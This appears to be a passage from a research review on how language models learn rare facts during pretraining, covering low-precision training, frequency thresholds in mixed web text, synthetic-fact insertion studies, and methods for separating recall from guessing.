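Lucky guesses raise the first-token accuracy of both models, but that need not affect the multiplier. Suppose guesses are right 37 percent of the time, as for bioS universities. A model that knows half of the universities and guesses the rest then scores 68.5 percent. If this holds for both models, each model's accuracy reaches 68.5 percent at the number of exposures where its knowledge reaches 50 percent, so the horizontal distance between the two models' curves is the same for accuracy as for knowledge.

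Lu and Zhang prove a general version of this. If a score depends on knowledge in the same way for both models, and always rises when knowledge rises, the gap between the curves at corresponding levels doesn't change. (With only nine groups and straight lines between them, this is exact for a correction like the one for guessing and approximate for others.)

The argument fails when training changes how the score relates to knowledge. If 4-bit arithmetic harmed learning of the day and year of birth but not the month, a first-token test of birth dates would show no difference between the models. If it made a model more likely to give confident wrong answers about people it hadn't learned, that model would make fewer lucky guesses, which would account for some of its apparent delay. Reasoning about the score alone can't rule out such effects. The whole-value results are useful because they could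 have disagreed with the first-token ones.

Even a reliable multiplier doesn't measure how much either model knows. First-token accuracy may shift both curves too far to the left, making facts seem to need fewer exposures than they do. The comparison is also uninformative if every model scores close to 0 or 100 percent.

### What Lu and Zhang did not test

Lu and Zhang didn't test paraphrased questions, so they measured a delay in learning to complete familiar biography sentences. The delay in learning to answer questions could be larger or smaller.

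All the runs also present the biographies in the same order. This makes the comparison between formats fairer, but the intervals don't include the variation that a different order would add. For a person who appears twice, it could matter whether both exposures come early or one comes near the end.

Lu and Zhang's largest model has 97 million parameters, and none of their models trained on more than a billion tokens. Agrusa and colleagues, who trained models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, found that the ranking of 4-bit methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first. I therefore trust Lu and Zhang's ranking of the remedies less than their finding that 4-bit training slows the learning of rare facts. Neither result shows how large the slowdown is in a commercial model.

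The size of the slowdown matters because faster training leaves time for extra exposures. Thinking Machines Lab trained a recent model with 4-bit numbers in part of the forward pass, which computes the predictions, and 8-bit numbers in the backward pass, which computes the updates. In its largest pretraining jobs, this was 8 percent faster than using 8 bits throughout. In the most similar setup that Lu and Zhang tested, the multiplier was 1.23, compared with 1.11 for 8-bit training, so rare facts needed about 11 percent more exposures than with 8-bit training. The 8 and 11 percent figures are too close, and the 11 percent too uncertain, to tell whether the faster training would make up for the slower learning. The extra text would also have to mention the same rare facts again.

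### A collapse that depends on the score

*Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) studied even coarser numbers and reached a more dramatic result. It used ternary models, in which most weights can take only three values, and bioS-style biographies of between 75,000 and 1.96 million people, depending on the size of the model. Each person appeared 1,000 times, so the study measures how much a model can store, not how quickly it learns rare facts. The score is the number of bits stored per parameter, calculated from the loss. Each dataset holds 2.25 bits per parameter, slightly more than a model can be expected to store.

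With a standard training schedule, the smallest ternary model stored 36 percent as much as a 16-bit model of the same size, and the largest stored only 6 percent as much. Measured by loss, the ternary models were much closer to the 16-bit models, except at the largest size. Their perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, was 1.4 to 1.6 times as high in models of up to about 25 million parameters, and 2.9 times as high at 50 million.

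The larger ternary models gained knowledge at first, then seemed to lose most of it late in training. This happened when the learning rate stayed too long in a certain range. When the learning rate instead stayed high for 90 percent of training and then dropped quickly, models of three sizes kept about a quarter of the 16-bit capacity.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar scored each token separately and found that nearly all of the late loss came from the birth month, the first token of the date. None of the ternary models they scored this way had learned the months. Before the collapse, the models spread their probability almost evenly over the 12 months, for a loss of about 2.6 nats. Afterwards they were confidently wrong, with losses between 6 and 16 nats. Their losses on names, cities, days and years hardly changed.

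The capacity formula adds up the losses on all attributes, so a very large loss on the month can cancel out the knowledge measured on all the others. If the total fell below zero, Paudel and Sheshappanavar set it to zero. For the model with about 25 million parameters, this gives 9 percent of the 16-bit capacity. Setting each attribute's negative score to zero separately gives 13 percent. A third method, which compares how well the model predicts the attributes of people inside and outside its training data, gives 19 percent and shows no drop at the collapse. Paudel and Sheshappanavar do not settle how much knowledge the models actually lost.

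First-token accuracy would have missed the collapse, because the month was right about as often as a guess both before and after it. It would also have been misleading for the 16-bit model of the same size, which had learned the day and the year almost perfectly but named the right month only 7 percent of the time, no better than guessing. A first-token test would suggest that this model had learned nothing about anyone's birth date, and a whole-value test would be little better, whereas scoring each part of the date separately shows what it had learned.

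The choice of score matters much less for the models that avoided the collapse. At about 25 million parameters, the ternary model's capacity is between 22 and 24 percent of the 16-bit model's under all three methods. The conclusion that ternary models store far less than 16-bit models is therefore much safer than the conclusion that they forget most of what they have stored.

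## Do the findings carry over to real text?

Most experiments with invented biographies train models on those biographies alone. Commercial models are trained on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and any one person's details are a tiny part of that text. Researchers have moved towards those conditions in steps, giving up some control over the data each time.

### Biographies mixed into web text

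Gu and colleagues trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on mixtures of SynBio and FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. Recall stayed near zero until the share of biographies passed a threshold, and then it jumped. With 320,000 people, a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25 percent or less of the training tokens, and it improved steadily only above 30 percent. With 1.28 million people, a 410-million-parameter model scored near zero at 30 percent and about 80 percent at 40 percent. Validation loss also changed abruptly, so the jump in recall isn't an effect of requiring the whole value to be right.

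Longer training did not make up for a small share. The exposure counts in the table are calculated from the length of each run and of a typical biography.

| Model and population | Share of biographies | Exposures per person | Exposures per billion training tokens | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters, 320,000 people | 20% | 200 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 70 million parameters, 320,000 people | 20% | 3,000 | 6 | Near zero |
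| 70 million parameters, 320,000 people | 40% | 400 | 12 | 17% (birth dates) to 51% (majors) |
| 410 million parameters, 1.28 million people | 20% | 200 | 1.6 | Near zero |
| 410 million parameters, 1.28 million people | 30% | 75 | 2.3 | Near zero |
| 410 million parameters, 1.28 million people | 40% | 100 | 3.1 | About 80% |

The larger model recalled most facts after 100 exposures in one mixture and almost none after 200 in another. How often a person appears relative to the rest of the training data seems to matter much more than the total number of exposures.

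This helps explain why Lu and Zhang's small models learned many facts when biographies made up only 7 percent of their mixture with web text. Those runs used at most about a billion tokens, so a person with 16 exposures appeared at least 16 times per billion tokens, which is more often than anyone in the table.

### Why a model might ignore facts it has room for

At two bits per parameter, the 70-million-parameter model could hold about 140 million bits, far more than the about 15 million needed for the attributes of 320,000 people. Gu and colleagues' explanation is that web text can use up any amount of capacity, so the facts have to compete for it.

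They compare the model to somebody packing a knapsack, who takes the items with the most value per kilogram first. Here the weight is capacity and the value is the reduction in average loss. The argument, slightly simplified, has four steps:

1. If a fact makes up a fraction *f* of the training examples, storing one bit of it lowers the average loss by *f* bits.
2. The loss on web text falls with capacity *M* roughly as *C* + *A* × *M*^(−*a*), where *C*, *A* and *a* are constants. One more bit of capacity therefore lowers it by about *a* × *A* × *M*^(−*a*−1), which shrinks as the model grows.
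3. A model that uses its capacity as well as possible spends it on web text until that return drops below *f*. Only then is the fact worth storing.
4. The threshold frequency is therefore proportional to *M*^(−(*a*+1)).

In SynBio everybody appears equally often, so all the facts cross the threshold together and recall jumps.

To test the formula, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 people into 100 groups whose frequencies followed a power law, and made biographies 1 percent of the training mixture. For each model size, they defined the threshold frequency as that of the most frequent group on which accuracy was below 80 percent. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15. The formula predicts an exponent of 1.28, using *a* = 0.283 from the web-text loss curve. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times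 as rare.

The match is good, but the theory describes an ideally trained model and doesn't explain how training produces one. Huang and colleagues' small networks forgot what they had learned about a rare task before its next examples arrived, and such forgetting would also make frequency matter more than the total count. Both explanations may be partly right.

Removing some of the training data can therefore raise a model's score. Keeping a random 56 percent of the 1.28 million people raised the 410-million-parameter model's score from near zero to 39.8 percent, because each remaining person appeared more often. Keeping 62.5 percent still left the score near zero.

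The same method worked on real biographies. Gu and colleagues collected Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people, added paraphrases, and continued training an existing model on a mixture in which this text made up 10 percent. Dropping half of the people quadrupled the number of facts learned. Adding short lines with just a name, birth date and occupation, so that the same number of tokens contained more facts, increased the number learned up to 20-fold. This is the best evidence that the frequency effect doesn't depend on templates. Gu and colleagues point out that the sudden jump may carry over less well, because real facts differ in difficulty and would cross their thresholds at different points.

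### Invented facts in ordinary pretraining

A 10 percent share is still far higher than in normal practice. Wikipedia, for example, supplied less than 0.1 percent of OLMo 2's training tokens. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) came much closer to normal practice. It trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on web text with biographies, book passages and test questions inserted. Each inserted text appeared between 0 and 256 times, with the number chosen at random. Together, the insertions made up 0.08 percent of a 100-billion-token corpus.

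They then put the same insertions into 500 billion tokens. At the same number of exposures, the models retained nearly every kind of text less well, as expected if retention depends on relative frequency. The larger model needed fewer exposures than the smaller one. When the insertions came only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not retained them.

The result also depended heavily on the prompt. After 16 exposures, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens almost always supplied the missing detail when the prompt contained most of the biography, but it did much worse when given only the name. Most of the models trained on exact copies of each biography, the condition in which Allen-Zhu and Li's models failed to associate facts with names. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases did better from the name alone at high exposure counts, so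 the benefit of varied wording seems to carry over to ordinary pretraining.

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that shows what happens between exposures. The researchers resumed pretraining partly trained OLMo models, adding 120 invented passages on subjects such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, 100 training steps apart. After every step, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the final phrase of test sentences.

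Each exposure to a fact raised its probability, which then fell until the next exposure. The probability rose over time only because each new exposure came before the previous gain had fully faded. In a half-trained model with 7 billion parameters, every tenfold increase in the number of steps since the last exposure removed about 25 percent of the gain for repeated passages and 21 percent for paraphrased ones, when the test sentence came straight from the passage. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than a 1-billion-parameter model, but further pretraining did not make the gains larger.

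Chang and colleagues extended these decay lines to the point where nothing would be left of what the model had learned, and suggested that a model can never learn a fact whose appearances are further apart than that. For the larger model, the estimates range from about 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens. I would not rely on these figures, because they followed the decay for only about 6 billion tokens. Using a batch one-sixteenth the size also reduced one of the estimates from about 100 billion tokens to 3 billion.

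They measured only probabilities, so their experiment doesn't show when a model could answer a question. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, also tested question answering, using texts of the same kind. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on 210 billion tokens. Every 1,000 steps, a program checked the probability the model assigned to the facts and adjusted how often to show them. The finished model answered 25 percent of the related questions correctly. The inserted texts made up about 0.01 percent of the training tokens, so a model can learn to answer questions about invented facts even when they make up a realistic share of its training data. But because the program kept changing the frequency, the result doesn't show how many exposures another fact would need.

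### From fictional articles to questions

Templates and short passages still differ from what people write on the web. In FictionalQA, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o invent 100 events and describe each one in 15 documents, styled as news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate manuals and blog posts. They fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on batches that were 5 percent fiction and 95 percent web text, then tested the models with four-option multiple-choice questions.

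Training on the documents alone, with no questions, raised the scores, and larger models gained more. Bare lists of the facts helped least, although the models came close to memorizing them. This fits the other evidence that varied wording helps, but there were far fewer lists than documents, so training also repeated each list much more often.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues then took a third of the events and withheld all documents about them. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

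| Questions about | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Events withheld from training | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

The model improved almost as much on events it had never read about. The half-point difference is well within the random error, which is nearly two points if the questions are independent. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore think the model learned mainly the general character of the texts.

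The answer options show one way this could happen. The wrong options are answers to other questions, selected by a small language model, often badly. For the question of who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper phenomenon", the options are "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright", and only the last is a person. "Western and Eastern" appeared among the options for almost a third of the questions, and the untrained model often ranked it first. Learning to rank it lower, which requires no knowledge of any event, accounts for about a quarter of the questions about training events that the model newly got right.

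Without the withheld events, a 13-point gain would have looked like successful learning. Chang and colleagues' test sentences may have a milder form of the same problem. One ends in "Mars' inhabitants", a phrase that becomes more likely once a model has learned that the passage is about Mars.

### When the name gives the answer away

When attributes are assigned at random, a model's accuracy on people absent from training shows how well it can guess. Datasets of real people lack this control, and a real person's name can suggest the answer, as the French actors' names did for BERT. A guess based on a name can get the whole value right, not just the first token.

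Saynova and colleagues developed a method, PRISM, for collecting separate examples of exact recall, heuristics (shortcuts such as going by the name) and guesswork. It also sets aside completions that aren't facts at all. PRISM makes three checks:

1. **Is the answer a fact of the right type?** A question about a birthplace needs a place, so "the" doesn't count.
2. **Is the answer stable?** It must be among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings of the question. An answer that appears for only one wording counts as guesswork.
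3. **Could a shortcut explain it?** PRISM looks for words shared by the subject and the answer, for names that suggest a country or language, and for answers that the question's wording favours whoever the subject is. To count as exact recall, an answer must pass these filters, be correct and concern a subject popular enough for the model to have plausibly memorized it.

Saynova and colleagues collected examples of heuristics by asking three models about invented people. The models can't have stored anything about these people, so an answer that stays the same across several wordings of a question must come from a heuristic. They found more than 8,000 such answers for each model. Consistent answers are therefore not enough to show that a model has stored a fact.

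The models also process these cases differently. When the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt, the probability of the answer fell by up to 80 percent for exact recall and hardly at all for heuristics. In a separate analysis of which internal states matter, the average result for an equal mix of recall, heuristics and guesswork looked like recall. A study that examines only correct answers could therefore mistake many heuristics and guesses for recall. PRISM's filters miss some shortcuts, however, and the models tested, GPT-2 XL and two versions of Llama 2, are old.

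This affects the guess baseline. In bioS, every name is equally uninformative, so one baseline figure per attribute is enough. For real people, a fair baseline would have to account for what each name suggests. Even Wei and colleagues' invented biographies need some care, because the program chose names to suit each person's nationality. The biographies they never inserted provide the right comparison.

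### Real references in released models

Researchers who study released models cannot change the training data and usually cannot see it. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the 8,913 references they received. Their score combines a reference's accuracy with its relevance to the topic. They used the number of works on a topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly literature, as a stand-in for how often the topic appears in training data.

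For 16 models whose size is known and which use all their parameters for every token, the scores roughly follow

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of works, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Size and topic frequency together explain 60 percent of the variance. Size alone explains 42 percent, and frequency adds 18. Within single model families, the fits explain 74 to 94 percent, but each family has only three to six models, and a line through three points often fits well.

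Even the largest models do worse on rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, for which OpenAlex lists 32 works. Larger models also correctly cited less well-known papers. The median citation count of the papers Llama 3.1 referenced correctly was 2,419 for the model with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the one with 405 billion.

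These results agree with the controlled experiments, but they do not isolate the effect of exposure. The model chooses which references to give. On climate change it can pick ten famous papers from 1.2 million, while on rural school dropout it would need to know almost a third of the catalogue's entries. The second task would be harder even if every paper appeared equally often in the training data. Models of the same size also differ in how their developers trained them, and their scores differed by up to 0.23. Smith and colleagues say themselves that a causal test would require pretraining experiments that vary how often a concept appears. (One of them co-founded the service that checked the references. The others compared it with human judgements, and it never accepted a fabricated reference.)

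Gu and colleagues' check on released models has a similar limitation. They measured a subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views and found that larger models in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families could answer questions about less popular subjects. The minimum popularity at which models could answer fell at different rates in different families.

### Thresholds, exponents and capacity

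Models recall frequent facts more easily than rare ones, and larger models can recall rarer facts. Both patterns appear in studies ranging from templated text to released models, and the random insertions in *Hubble* show that the number of exposures itself has an effect in ordinary pretraining. It is much less clear that any value measured on synthetic biographies applies elsewhere.

Gu and colleagues' 410-million-parameter model had a threshold of about three exposures per billion tokens. Their scaling rule would put the threshold for an 8-billion-parameter model at about 0.1 per billion, or ten exposures in 100 billion tokens. This is encouragingly close to the 16 exposures at which Wei and colleagues' model was nearly perfect. But the prompt in that test contained most of the biography, and the model did much worse when given only the name. A threshold therefore holds only for a particular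 kind of prompt, model and data mixture.

The trade-off between how often a fact appears and model size doesn't carry over directly either. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, making a fact ten times as frequent helped as much as making the model about seven times as large. In Smith and colleagues' formula, having ten times as many works on a topic helps only as much as doubling the model's size. This is probably because additional works on a topic mostly add new facts instead of repeating old ones.

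Zucchet and colleagues' models, trained only on biographies, got past their initial plateau soonest when the power-law exponent was between 0.6 and 0.8. None of the studies of web text tested whether the same range is best there. Smith and colleagues estimate an exponent of 1.23 for how often 65,026 concepts appear in the scholarly literature, a more unequal distribution than any Zucchet and colleagues tried. Counts of scholarly works may not match how often a training corpus states a fact, so the estimate is only a rough guide to real data.

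**Capacity per parameter.** A model can store two bits per parameter when it trains only on biographies. When the biographies are mixed with other text, the same model may store almost none of them. Real facts also take fewer bits than random ones if the model can partly predict them. For example, if a person's name narrows 200 possible birth cities to 20, the model needs to store only 4.3 bits instead of 7.6. The number of facts that fit into a real model therefore depends on how predictable they are, which nobody has measured for a whole training corpus.
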